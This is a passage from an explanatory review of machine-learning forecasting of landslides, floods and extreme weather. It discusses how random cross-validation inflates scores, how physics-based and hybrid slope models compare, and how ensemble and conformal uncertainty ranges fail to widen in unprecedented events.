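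Training on equal numbers of failed and stable slopes, which is common, also inflates the model's probabilities. If the stable points are a random sample, the correction is

real odds = model's odds × (share of slopes that fail / share that do not)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of failed and stable slopes gives one slope a 90% chance of failing in a storm, but only one slope in 1,000 actually fails. Correcting for that failure rate changes the odds from 9 to 1 to 9 to 999, so the real chance is about 0.9%. Such a model's output is therefore more useful for ranking slopes than as a probability.

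All 571 slides happened within the same few days, so the data don't record how the slopes would respond to a different storm. Rüther and colleagues therefore did not publish a susceptibility map.

### Where, when and after the event

Susceptibility models estimate where slopes are likely to fail, and rainfall thresholds estimate when. A typical threshold rule compares the rain of the past day with the rain of the week before, because wet soil needs less new rain to fail. Xiao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From typhoon rainfall to slope failure*, combined susceptibility estimates with thresholds designed for typhoon rain in Zixing City, China. Space-time models do both jobs by using recent rain to estimate the chance of a landslide in each place over the next few hours.

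Detection models find landslides in satellite images after the event. Their maps can become training data for forecasting models, so their errors matter too. The usual score is the area that both the model and the reference map mark as landslide, divided by the area that either marks. In *GeoPhysAdapter* (2026), a general model of satellite images scored only 0.22 across 55 events when researchers held out whole events from training. The model marked entire landslides that did not exist, which was a bigger problem than blurred boundaries.

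Results are much better for some other detection tasks. *WILD-SAM* (2026) describes a model that finds slow-moving slopes in radar measurements of ground movement. The model scored 0.90 in a region it was not trained on, compared with 0.77 and 0.65 for two older landslide models.

### How random test slopes flatter a model

The usual score for susceptibility models is the AUC (area under the curve). It equals the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen failed slope above a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

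In random cross-validation, researchers split the points at random into, say, five groups and test the model on each group after training it on the other four. But landslides cluster, so a test slope will often be close to a training slope with similar rock, soil and rain. A model can then score well by fitting conditions specific to that place. Spatial cross-validation instead groups the points by location and holds out a whole area at a time.

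Kumar, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Random Cross-Validation Produces Biased Assessment of Machine Learning Performance*, compared random and spatial cross-validation on 1,460 landslides in southern Peru. Across seven kinds of model, random cross-validation often gave scores 6–18% higher. The k-nearest-neighbours model, which predicts from the *k* training points most similar to the new one, helps explain the gap. Its best *k* was 27 under random cross-validation, where it did well by copying a few close matches, but 241 under spatial cross-validation, which kept those neighbours out of the training data.

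Random cross-validation also exaggerated the value of more data. When Kumar and colleagues increased the share of training data used from 10% to 100%, this model's AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.90 under random cross-validation, but only from 0.80 to 0.83 under spatial cross-validation. Most of the gain under random cross-validation came from having more training points near the test points, whose labels the model could reproduce.

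The gap was wider in Norway. Rüther and colleagues trained decision-tree models on the Hans landslides and chose the test slopes in four ways. One version added a location term, so its prediction for a slope could also use information from nearby slopes. The table shows the average AUC on the test slopes.

| Test slopes | With location term | Without location term |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.90 | 0.87 |
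| Small blocks in a checkerboard | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Five compact clusters | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Large blocks | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The location term improved predictions when training slopes were nearby and worsened them when they were far away. The choice of test also changed which causes looked important. The model without a location term, tuned on random splits, relied most on how easily the rock weathers and on the storm's rain, while the version Rüther and colleagues prefer, with the location term and small blocks, relied most on the direction a slope faces and its elevation.

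The small blocks were a compromise, which makes sense for filling gaps inside the area a storm has hit. Large blocks and clusters are closer to the problem of predicting slides in a new region, and there the models did only a little better than guessing. Even this test is easier than predicting slides in a new storm, because the same storm hit both the held-out slopes and the training slopes.

Testing on spatially separate areas does not lower scores in every region. In *Synergising Local Geo-Environmental Characteristics with Spatial Context for Enhancing Landslide Susceptibility Mapping* (2026), five spatially separated folds gave about the same scores as a random split, with a best average AUC of 0.95. The result may depend on how far apart the folds are and how much the terrain varies between them.

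Spatial cross-validation can also be too harsh, because a model cannot learn the effect of a rock type that occurs only in the held-out area. *Influence of river incision on landslides triggered in Nepal* (2025) tests a model on alternating grid squares and requires the training squares to contain every category of the inputs. Kumar and colleagues similarly warn about folds that force a model to extrapolate without the researchers noticing. Whether this extrapolation is a flaw depends on how the model will be used, since a new region may also contain unfamiliar rock. Methods that map a model's area of applicability try to flag such places in advance.

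### Holding out whole earthquakes

Earthquakes allow a stricter test, because researchers have mapped thousands of landslides after each of several large earthquakes. They can train a model on some earthquakes and test it on one it has not seen. This also matches how the models would be used in an emergency, when rescuers need a map before anyone has surveyed the damage.

Farahani and Ghayoomi (2025), in *A Soil Moisture-Informed Seismic Landslide Model Using SMAP Satellite Data*, trained a random forest on landslides from earthquakes in Nepal, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Indonesia and Haiti. The AUC was 0.95 on a random 30% of the points. When they trained on four earthquakes and tested on the fifth, it ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 and averaged 0.86. This means that when comparing a failed point with a stable one, the model rated the stable point as more likely to fail in 14% of pairs on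 average, up from 5% in the random test.

In some places, the model's probabilities degraded more than its ranking. Farahani and Ghayoomi grouped predictions by probability and measured the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of points that failed. The gap was 0.04 on the random split, but 0.24 for Nepal, where the model predicted too many slides, and 0.14 for New Zealand, where it predicted too few. It was between 0.03 and 0.07 for the other three earthquakes, and a user could not have known in advance how large it would be for the next one.

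Part of the drop may come from the inputs. The satellite soil moisture data have cells 9 km wide, so many slides from one earthquake share the same value. With a random split, a model could use these values to match test slopes to training slopes from the same earthquake and base its predictions on them, which it can't do when the earthquake is new.

Landslide models transfer better to new earthquakes when their training data include better evidence of which slopes stay stable. Most such models learn almost entirely from earthquakes that caused landslides. *Global database and prediction model of earthquake-triggered landslides* (Fang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added to the training data 44 strong earthquakes that caused no widespread landslides, each checked on satellite images with 3-metre pixels. The average AUC on held-out earthquakes rose from 0.873 to 0.914. Slopes that stay up under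 strong shaking are much better evidence of stability than random points outside mapped landslides, and the model learned to predict low probabilities on resistant terrain even when the shaking was strong.

Training on more events also seems to help landslide models, as training on more catchments helps river models. In *Training set size takes precedence over similarity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied models trained on four or eight other earthquakes to the Jishishan earthquake in China, and found that the size of the training set mattered more than its similarity to the new event.

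These tests mainly measure transfer to new places, not extrapolation to stronger shaking. The five earthquakes Farahani and Ghayoomi used had magnitudes between 7.2 and 7.8, and two were 7.8, so none was stronger than all the others.

### A susceptibility map and Hurricane Helene

Hurricane Helene was a later and more extreme test storm, reaching the southern Appalachians in September 2024 just after another spell of heavy rain. *Insights into widespread landsliding in southern Appalachia from Hurricane Helene* (2026) reports that the two together brought up to 848 mm of rain.

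In *Landslide Prediction Validation in Western North Carolina After Hurricane Helene*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared their existing susceptibility map of the area with 1,792 landslides from Helene. They had made the map with a random forest trained on 4,794 earlier landslides and 5,000 points without one. More than half of the Helene landslides were on land with a susceptibility above 60%.

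This comparison includes only slopes that failed, so its apparent success does not show that the map has skill. If half the region's land also had a susceptibility above 60%, a map with no skill would do about as well. Judging the map would require the share of all land at each susceptibility level, or a set of slopes that received similar rain and did not fail. Slides also occurred at every level of susceptibility.

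The list of landslides was also compiled early. According to the US Geological Survey's *Preliminary Field Report of Landslide Hazards Following Hurricane Helene*, agency staff located slides in the first three weeks from satellite images, aircraft, media and field reports, so the list probably favours large and visible slides.

The map did not include Helene's rain, which Lin and colleagues found matched the pattern of landslides more closely than any other factor did. A fixed map can show which slopes are weak, but not which of them a storm will soak. During the emergency, US Geological Survey scientists made a relative hazard map by combining early estimates of Helene's rain with simple measures of susceptibility. The same paper shows this map beside the landslides mapped later.

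There is much less evidence on unprecedented events for landslides than for floods and weather. River and weather researchers have withheld the largest events from training and scored forecasts of many thousands of record-breaking values. The landslide studies withhold places or events, but not specifically the most extreme ones. The Helene test involves an extreme storm but includes no stable slopes for comparison.

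### The factor of safety

Physically based models calculate whether a slope can hold its own weight. The simplest treats the slope as an endless sheet of soil of even thickness that may slide on the layer below. Its factor of safety is the strength that resists sliding divided by the force that drives it, so the slope fails when the factor drops below 1. Dahal and Lombardo (2024), in *Towards physics-informed neural networks for landslide prediction*, use a version that rearranges to

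FS = *C* / (*tρg* sin *α*) + (tan *φ* / tan *α*) × (1 − *mρ*ᵥᵥ/*ρ*)

*C* is the soil's cohesion (how well it sticks together), *t* its thickness, *ρ* its density, *g* gravity, *α* the angle of the slope and *φ* the friction angle, which measures how well the grains grip each other. *ρ*ᵥᵥ is the density of water, and *m* is the saturated share of the soil's thickness. Water in the pores pushes the grains apart and weakens the friction, so the factor falls as *m* rises.

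The table shows how the stability of a 35° slope depends on soil cohesion, in kilopascals (kPa), when the soil is 1.5 m thick, is twice as dense as water and has a friction angle of 33°.

| Cohesion | Factor of safety when dry | Saturated share at which the slope fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kPa | 1.11 | 23% |
| 5 kPa | 1.22 | 48% |
| 10 kPa | 1.52 | Never (1.06 when fully saturated) |

The formula does not use data on past landslides, so it works the same way for an unrecorded water level as for a common one. This is the main reason to trust it further than a learned model in an unprecedented storm. Its output levels off once the soil is fully saturated (*m* = 1), because more rain cannot raise *m* further. This limit has a physical meaning, unlike the ceiling of a river LSTM, but the formula leaves out other ways a storm can start a slide, such as water cutting away the foot of a slope.

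The weakness of physically based models is their soil data. A small difference in cohesion determines whether the slope in the table fails early in a storm or never fails. Soil thickness matters just as much, because the formula divides cohesion by thickness. Engineers can measure these properties on one slope but not on every slope in a region, so regional models often assume a single value everywhere. Calculating what share of the soil the rain saturates also requires data on how quickly water enters and drains from the soil. A physically based model can therefore respond reasonably to record rain and still predict failures on the wrong slopes.

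The chance of a rare slope failure is uncertain even when the soil statistics are known. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (Robjanghvad and Youwai, 2026) studied single slopes whose soil strength varies from point to point. Its neural network, trained on the equations without solved examples, matched the factor of safety from standard engineering software to within 2–3%. But a scatter of 3% can double a failure probability of one in 1,000, because few simulated slopes lie close to the limit. An older engineering method gave failure probabilities 2.6 and 8.3 times lower.

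### Learning soil properties from past landslides

Dahal and Lombardo tried to estimate the missing soil data with a neural network, in a model similar to the hybrid river models. The network takes in each slope's steepness, geology, vegetation, soil texture, recent rain and earthquake shaking, and outputs the slope's friction angle and ratio of cohesion to thickness. Physical equations use these two values to predict whether the slope failed, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the mapped landslides.

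The equations first give the factor of safety and then the critical acceleration, (FS − 1)*g* sin *α*, at which the soil begins to slide. If *r* is the critical acceleration divided by the peak acceleration of the ground, the soil moves a distance *D* in centimetres, where

log₁₀ *D* = 0.215 + log₁₀[(1 − *r*)^2.341 × *r*^(−1.438)]

The chance of a landslide is then 1/(1 + e^(5 − *D*)), where *D* is the movement in centimetres, so a movement of 5 cm gives a 50% chance. The dry slope with a cohesion of 5 kPa in the table has a critical acceleration of about 0.13 *g*. Peak shaking of 0.4 *g* would move it 3.4 cm and give a 17% chance of a landslide, while 0.5 *g* would move it 5.8 cm and give a 69% chance.

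Dahal and Lombardo tested the model on landslides from the 2015 Gorkha earthquake in Nepal. The AUC was between 0.86 and 0.90 in each of ten folds with random cross-validation, and between 0.69 and 0.89 with spatial folds. An ordinary neural network they had tested earlier on the same data and folds scored 0.58 in the fold where the new model scored 0.69. The ordinary network also produced a large cluster of false alarms in the south-east of the region, which the new model did not.

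This is one of the few direct comparisons of learned models with and without slope physics, and it suggests that physics helps most where the training data are least useful. But it covers only one earthquake, and the clearest gain is in one fold. Dahal and Lombardo also set *m* to zero because the earthquake struck in the dry season, so the test does not cover storms.

The estimated soil properties are within the usual range but may still be wrong. The network uses shaking as one of the inputs for estimating them, although the strength of dry soil should not depend on an earthquake that has not happened yet. The network could therefore adjust its soil estimates to compensate for errors in the equations, as LSTMs did inside flawed river models. Checking this would require a regional survey of soil strength, and Dahal and Lombardo know of only one, from Northridge in California.

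### When the forecast puts the rain in the wrong place

An early-warning system has to act on forecast rain, and a small error in the forecast can place the heaviest rain in the wrong valley. In July 2025, for example, rain that was forecast over the sea fell on Hong Kong.

Ozeki, Rizk and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Learning Displacement-Robust Representations for Landslide Early Warning under Rainfall Forecast Uncertainty*, collected data on 253 landslides from 2021 and 2022 in 19 areas of Japan, each 10 km across. Their models predict whether a landslide will occur in the next eight hours, using 40 hours of observed rain and eight hours of forecast rain. The forecast extrapolates the movement of rain seen on radar, so it can't predict new rain that forms along the way. They trained the models on the first 70% of the period and tested them on the rest.

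The study compared its model with two deep networks and with the method Japan uses in practice. That method simulates rain flowing through three linked water tanks with fixed parameters, much like a conceptual river model, and checks how unusual the result is for the area. The table shows each model's precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, when it was set to catch 80% of the landslides.

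| Model | With observed rain | With forecast rain |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's tank method | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| CTLGNet (deep network) | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| LiteTransNet (deep network) | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Ozeki and colleagues' model | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Both deep networks beat the tank method when given observed rain but did worse than it when given forecast rain, when three out of four of their warnings were false. The tank method adds up rain over a long period, which probably makes it less sensitive to errors in the last few hours. Testing only on observed rain would have led to choosing the wrong model for daily use.

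To make their own model more robust, Ozeki and colleagues trained it on copies of past storms with the rain shifted and the terrain left in place. The shifts build up from hour to hour, as real forecast errors do. The model learns to treat the original and shifted versions of a storm as similar if they have the same outcome. When given forecast rain, it performed about 50% better than a model trained directly on forecast rain. Its precision was 37 percentage points higher than the tank method's, which the paper describes as a 37% lead, though precision more than doubled.

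The comparison probably overstates the new model's advantage, because the two deep networks were designed for other tasks, one for mapping susceptibility and the other for predicting how far a known landslide will move. All the areas had more than three landslides in two years, so warnings would be wrong more often in a typical area. The training and test data came from the same 19 areas, so the results do not show how the model would perform on terrain it was not trained on.

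## Whether uncertainty estimates widen when they should

Large errors beyond the training record would do less harm if forecasts came with uncertainty ranges that widened with the errors. A dam operator who sees a forecast of 60 mm per day with a range of 55 to 65 will prepare differently from one who sees a range of 40 to 200. But most methods get their ranges from past errors or from how much several models disagree, and neither necessarily grows when an event is more extreme than any in the training record.

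### Uncertainty about the event and about the model

Part of the uncertainty in a flood forecast, called aleatoric uncertainty, exists because the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Two storms may bring the same average rain to a catchment, but one drops most of it on steep rock and causes a larger flood. More data of the same kind will not reduce this uncertainty. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from the model. If few past storms resemble today's, many different functions fit the training data equally well but give different forecasts for today. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data include more storms like today's.

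A novel extreme should raise the uncertainty about the model, because the training data no longer determine the answer. The increase should be smaller if the data include similar events from other places. Uncertainty from chance may also grow, since errors in measured rain and flow tend to be larger in big floods, but a model can learn how fast it grows only from the floods in its training data.

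Several networks can estimate both kinds if each one outputs a distribution instead of a single number. The variance of the combined forecast is then

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

Suppose three networks forecast 18, 20 and 22 mm per day for an ordinary storm, each with a standard deviation of 3. The average variance is 9 and the variance of the means is 2.7, so the combined standard deviation is 3.4. For a record storm, the networks forecast 40, 60 and 80, each with a standard deviation of 8. The average variance is then 64 and the variance of the means is 267, so the combined standard deviation is 18. Most of the increase comes from disagreement between the networks, so the method depends on them disagreeing about the record storm.

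### Networks that output a distribution

Klotz, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation with deep learning for rainfall–runoff modeling*, compared four ways of adding uncertainty to an LSTM, using 531 US catchments. Three were mixture density networks, whose last layer outputs the centres, widths and weights of several simple curves. The forecast distribution is the weighted sum of these curves:

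*p*(flow) = *w*₁*f*₁(flow) + *w*₂*f*₂(flow) + … , with the weights adding up to 1

Training minimises −log *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability density at the observed flow. One version of the model mixes ten normal curves. Another mixes three asymmetric Laplace curves, which have fatter tails and can be skewed, as errors in river flow often are. The third mixes an unlimited number of asymmetric curves.

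To test calibration, Klotz and colleagues counted how often the observed flow was below each percentile of the forecast. The mixture of three asymmetric curves was the best calibrated. It learned on its own to use one curve mostly for low flows, another for falling flows and the third for rising flows and peaks. The unlimited mixture's ranges were too narrow at high flows.

These results average over all days between 1995 and 2005. Klotz and colleagues warn that overly wide ranges at low flows can offset overly narrow ones at high flows, so a good overall result does not establish that the ranges are reliable in floods.

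A mixture density network's loss never rewards a wide forecast range for conditions absent from the training data. The LSTM's bounded memory also limits every percentile of the forecast, so the range eventually stops widening as storms grow. For a rare event, Klotz and colleagues suggest perturbing the network and checking how much the forecast distribution moves.

Networks can also learn chosen percentiles directly. For the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.95 times the error when the flow is above the forecast and 0.05 times the error when it is below, which pushes the forecast up until only 5% of training flows exceed it. *QDeepGR4J* (2025) describes a hybrid trained this way for Australian rivers, in which the soil store of a conceptual model feeds into an LSTM. On test data, its 90% ranges scored better than a plain LSTM's in six of seven states and slightly worse in Queensland, on a measure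 that penalises both wide ranges and flows outside the range. On one Queensland river, the hybrid's wider ranges captured more of the flood peaks but also overestimated some, which could cause false alarms.

### Dropout and ensembles of river networks

The fourth method that Klotz and colleagues tested was Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. In Monte Carlo dropout, the forecaster keeps switching units off after training, runs the network many times, and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty estimate.

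On the US catchments, dropout's ranges were too narrow at high flows. The middle 80% of its forecast distribution was about a third narrower than that of the mixture of three asymmetric curves. This is partly because dropout varies only the network and leaves out chance. Other evidence is mixed. Klotz and colleagues cite two studies. In one, on soil moisture, dropout also underestimated uncertainty until the researchers added a term for chance. In the other, on a single river, dropout gave wider and more reliable ranges than an ensemble.

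A more common approach is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. In the full version, called a deep ensemble, each network outputs a distribution. Hydrologists often use a simpler version in which each network outputs one number, and they treat the spread between those numbers as the uncertainty.

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, tested the simpler version on record flows. They trained ten LSTMs on 269 catchments in western Canada with data from 1980 to 2005, and tested them on 2013 to 2022. The ensemble's median NSE was 0.75, which is typical for such models. They then compared the size of the errors with the spread:

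ratio = standard deviation of the errors / (ensemble spread × √((*M* + 1)/*M*))

*M* is the number of members, and the square root is 1.05 when *M* = 10. The ratio is 1 if the real flow behaves like an eleventh member. On ordinary days the ratio was about 2.

| Days with observed flow above the training period's | Catchment-days | Errors relative to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 100,974 | 5.7 |
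| 95th percentile | 55,212 | 6.8 |
| 99th percentile | 13,295 | 10.4 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2,023 | 14.4 |
| Maximum | 603 | 17.9 |

If the errors followed a normal curve centred on zero, a 90% range calculated from the spread would contain 57% of flows at an error-to-spread ratio of 2.1 and 7% at a ratio of 17.9. The forecasts are too low in floods, so the real errors are not centred on zero and the true coverage could be worse.

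The ratio of 18 is higher than a forecaster would see in practice, because the days in the table were selected by their outcome, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. When Gallant and Wilson grouped the days by forecast flow instead, the ratio rose from 2.1 in the lowest tenth to 4.0 in the seventh and stayed between 4.0 and 4.4 through the highest tenth. They did not split the highest tenth further, so the ratio is unknown for days when the forecast itself was above the record.

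Some of the excess also doesn't reflect a flaw in the networks. The members were trained on squared error, so their spread leaves out random variation, and a ratio above 1 is normal. Gauge data also contain errors, because hydrologists calculate large flows from the water level using a curve extended past their measurements. Gallant and Wilson estimate that this error is usually 10–20% for high flows and larger where the curve extends far. They judge that it cannot explain such a steep rise on its own.

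Across most of the range of forecast flows, the ensemble's errors grew roughly as the spread to the power 1.3, so when the spread doubled, the errors became about 2.5 times as large. Multiplying every spread by the same number would therefore not fix the ensemble. A correction would have to depend on the flow, and applying it to flows beyond the record would require extrapolation.

The ensemble did much better at ranking days by their likely forecast error. When Gallant and Wilson removed the 10% of days with the largest spread, the root mean square error of the remaining forecasts fell to 29% of its original value. Removing the 10% with the largest errors would have reduced it to 14%. But removing the 10% with the highest forecast flow reduced it to 35%, so most of the information in the spread was that the river was high. All 269 catchments had a ratio above 1, including those where the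 ranking was excellent, so a forecaster who checked only the ranking would not notice that the ensemble's ranges were several times too narrow.

### Why members can agree and all be wrong

Gallant and Wilson explain the narrow spread by splitting each member's error into two parts:

error of member *m* = *b* + *δ*ₘ

The part *b* is common to all members, and *δ*ₘ comes from that member's random start. When one member's forecast is subtracted from another's, *b* cancels. The spread therefore measures only the *δ* part, however large *b* is. If the *δ* parts are independent with variance *σ*², the expected squared error of the ensemble average is

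*b*² + *σ*²/*M*

Adding members shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched.

Suppose ten LSTMs forecast a flood that reaches 150 mm per day. Their ceilings are near 73 mm per day, the average in the Swiss experiment. Their forecasts average 60 mm per day with a standard deviation of 2, so the error is 90, or 45 times the spread. Using a hundred LSTMs instead of ten would not reduce the error. The forecasts may even agree more closely as the storm grows, because each levels off near its model's ceiling.

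Besides a ceiling, the ensemble members share the same training floods, loss and rainfall data. If the gauges miss the centre of a storm, every member misses it. Giving the members different random weights doesn't change this. Members with different structures or training data would have less in common, although separately developed AI weather models also tend to miss the same record-breaking events.

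### Starting a weather model from many states

Weather forecasters have long made ensembles by running one model from many slightly different starting states, because nobody knows the current weather exactly. The same method can produce an ensemble from an AI model that gives a single forecast. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of it on the AI weather models FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO. The tests used 50-member forecasts for August 2022, when floods covered a third of Pakistan and southern China had a record heatwave.

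Two of the methods add smooth random noise:

new starting value = old value + *s* × *σ* × noise

Here *σ* is the variable's usual variability and *s* sets the strength, for example 0.35 for one type of noise. The other two methods look for the disturbances that grow fastest. They run the model six hours forward with and without a small disturbance, rescale the difference between the two runs, use it as the next disturbance, and repeat three times.

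None of the methods enlarges the disturbance in response to unprecedented weather, so the ensemble widens in a novel situation only if the model amplifies small differences there. The disturbances represent uncertainty about the current weather, not about the model.

Almeida and colleagues scored the ensembles on how well they separated days above the 99th percentile of local climate from other days, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no skill. For heat in China one day ahead, GraphCast with random noise scored 0.94, and ECMWF's AI ensemble, trained with a probabilistic loss, scored 0.96. GraphCast beat IFS-ENS up to six days ahead. Scores were lower for rain in Pakistan. GraphCast scored up to 0.86 one day ahead and stayed above 0.6 for a week, while FuXi fell from 0.83 to 0.32 over the forecast period and SFNO never reached 0.44. SFNO's rain forecasts come from a separate network trained on ERA5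 rather than on SFNO's own forecasts, which may explain the low scores.

Simple noise worked about as well as the more elaborate methods. The choice of model explained over 60% of the variation in this score for most variables. The choice of disturbance explained less than 10% of the variation in two other scores, one for the average forecast and one for the whole distribution. This suggests that much of the uncertainty about extremes lies in the models, and that one perturbed model cannot represent it. Almeida and colleagues cite work in which combining perturbed starting states with several trained versions of a model gave better probabilities but took more computing.

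Like the ranking test for rivers, their score for extremes measures ranking, so an ensemble can score well by separating heavy-rain days from dry ones even if it has too little spread. Maps forecast three days ahead had slightly less spread than those from the benchmark ensembles, and for rain the spread was smaller than in IFS-ENS at every spatial scale. The thresholds were also well below record levels, and ERA5 is an unreliable reference for rain in Pakistan.

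Another limit of perturbed AI weather models is that they lack the butterfly effect, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). In a physics-based model, even a minute disturbance grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two, because errors in small, fast processes spread to larger ones. This growth keeps an ensemble from being overconfident even when the starting state is almost exactly known. In the AI models, tiny disturbances grow slowly, at a rate that does not depend on their size.

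Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the slow growth of small disturbances in AI weather models to training data that leave out small scales and short time steps. Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. The one-hour version showed growth close to the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. With large disturbances, AI and physics-based ensembles spread at similar rates, so the slow growth may matter little for forecasts that start from realistic errors. It is still a reason to doubt small spreads in forecasts of downpours, which depend heavily on small-scale processes, though Hassanzadeh and colleagues did not test this.

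AI ensembles that learn to produce a distribution do not rely only on such disturbances. In one test, the total probability that GenCast and WeatherNext 2 assigned to heat records was about right.

### A tail from extreme value theory

A neural network trained on a few decades of river flow data cannot learn a 99.99th percentile by counting, because almost no training days exceed it. *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* (Pasche and Engelke, 2022) addresses this with the generalised Pareto distribution. One network first estimates a moderately high percentile, such as the 95th, for the current conditions *x*. Another then estimates the scale *σ* and shape *γ* of the excesses above it, also as functions of *x*. The generalised Pareto formula uses that percentile as its threshold and gives the flow that the river exceeds with any given smaller probability.

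If *γ* is 0.2, for example, the 99.9th percentile is the 95th percentile plus about 5.9 times *σ*. On a dry day with a 95th percentile of 10 mm per day and a *σ* of 2, the 99.9th percentile is about 22. On a day when heavy rain falls upstream, and the 95th percentile is 25 and *σ* is 6, it is about 61. The range is therefore wider on days with heavy rain, and it can extend beyond any flow in the record.

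The formula extrapolates only to rarer outcomes under conditions that the networks have seen. Under new conditions, the networks themselves must extrapolate to produce the moderate percentile, *σ* and *γ* that the formula uses. If their outputs level off, so does the forecast percentile.

Even within familiar conditions, a good estimate of a percentile is slightly unsafe as an upper bound, because flows exceed it slightly too often. High flows become rarer as they get larger, so setting the bound 5 mm too low adds more exceedances than setting it 5 mm too high removes. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, found this effect in simulations and on the river Aare at Bern, where the uncorrected percentiles from several models were mostly exceeded too often.

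### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of correcting the ranges of any model, using errors on data the model did not train on. Suppose that a forecaster has 99 past errors, each calculated as observed flow minus forecast flow, and wants an upper bound that holds 90% of the time. The recipe is to sort the errors and take the one in position

(99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90

from the bottom. If the 90th smallest error is 6 mm per day, the forecaster adds 6 to every forecast. A forecast of 5 gets an upper bound of 11, and a forecast of 60 gets an upper bound of 66.

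The proof assumes only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take each place in the combined ranking of 100 errors, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 old errors is at least 90%. This holds even for a bad model, because its larger errors produce a wider margin.

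An unprecedented storm breaks this condition. The 99 old cases do not represent its situation, so there is no reason to expect its error to rank evenly among theirs. The margin also stays at 6 mm per day however unusual the storm is. Forecasters can instead correct an upper percentile predicted by a network, which makes the range wider on some days than on others. The correction is still a constant, so any widening has to come from the network.

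The guarantee also applies only to the average over all days. If floods make up 1% of days, a bound can fail in every flood and still hold 90% of the time, as long as it holds on 90.9% of the other days. The true coverage also depends on the set of past errors used, and with 99 errors it typically varies by about 3 percentage points around 90%.

In a flood study from northern India, uncertainty ranges were much less reliable in high-risk areas than on average. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids*, mapped flash-flood risk in Himachal Pradesh using flood locations from 2018 to 2022 identified in satellite radar images. They tested the map on the 2023 monsoon, which killed over 400 people in the state. Their conformal ranges should have contained the outcome at 90% of locations but did so at 82.9%. In the two highest risk classes, coverage was only 45% and 59%.

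Those classes are based on the forecast, not the outcome, so the forecaster's dilemma does not explain the shortfall. Sharma and Sharma attribute it to errors in the radar-based flood data. An exceptional season could also have caused it by making the new cases unlike the old ones.

### Very high confidence on the Aare

Flood protection often needs far more than 90% confidence, and conformal prediction requires more past errors as the confidence level rises. With 99 past errors, a 99% bound uses the largest one, and a 99.9% bound would use the 100th smallest, which does not exist. By convention, the method then sets the bound to infinity, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. A finite 99.99% bound needs at least 9,999 past errors, or about 27 years of daily data.

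Pasche and colleagues replace the sorted list with a generalised Pareto curve fitted to the largest errors, which gives a finite margin at any level. Because the fitted margin can be too low, they use the upper end of its confidence range. They also give more weight to errors from the same time of year as the forecast, because the Aare floods mostly in late spring and summer. The weights range from one for errors from the same half-month to zero for errors from the opposite half-month.

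One study trained several percentile models on river flows from 1939 to 1951, measured their errors over the next ten years, and tested the bounds on the following 38. At the 99.99% level, the river should exceed the bound on about 1.4 days in the test period. Ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite bounds at the two highest confidence levels, and at the moderately high levels below them it gave worse coverage than no correction. The study's new method kept the number of exceedances within the target for every model and level. When the period used to measure errors had a different length, the method fell slightly short in a few cases, and the results depended partly on whether that period included the largest floods.

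This is the best coverage result for rare flows among these methods, but it has two limits. The new method gives up the exact guarantee because the Pareto formula is only an approximation for a finite record. Pasche and colleagues also left out all years after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed greatly. The omitted period includes August 2005, when another river had the largest flood in the Swiss training data. The bounds therefore held in a period that resembled the past, but the study does not show whether they would hold after such a change.

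### Margins that adapt to time or similarity

One remedy for changing conditions is to update the margin after every forecast. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies this to AI ensembles, including five-day temperature forecasts. The method widens the ensemble's 90% range by a margin *c* and then adjusts it:

new *c* = old *c* + *η* × (miss − 0.1)

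where "miss" is 1 if the outcome was outside the range and 0 otherwise, and *η* sets the speed. With *η* = 1 °C, a miss widens the margin by 0.9 °C and a hit narrows it by 0.1 °C, so nine hits cancel one miss. If the original ranges are too narrow, the margin grows until about one forecast in ten misses.

Adaptive conformal prediction does not need exchangeable data, because it adjusts its error margin as outcomes arrive. But the margin grows only after a miss, and the outcome of a five-day forecast is not known for five days. The method can help late in a long heatwave or as the climate warms, but not on the first day of a record event or in a flash flood that is over in hours. It could also meet its long-run coverage target even if every miss fell on an extreme day.

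Another remedy is to use errors from similar situations. In *Conformal Prediction for Time Series with Modern Hopfield Networks*, Auer, Gauch and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find past days on which the forecast model's errors were likely to resemble today's. Their method, HopCPT, calculates the margin mainly from those days. They compared it with other conformal methods on an LSTM's forecasts for 531 US rivers, with a target of 90% coverage.

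| Past errors that set the margin | Coverage | Width relative to the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally (standard method) | 90.9% | 100% |
| All, with recent ones counting more | 90.0% | 93% |
| Only the most recent | 84.6% | 75% |
| Recent ones, through a random forest | 92.7% | 76% |
| Those from similar situations (HopCPT) | 90.1% | 67% |

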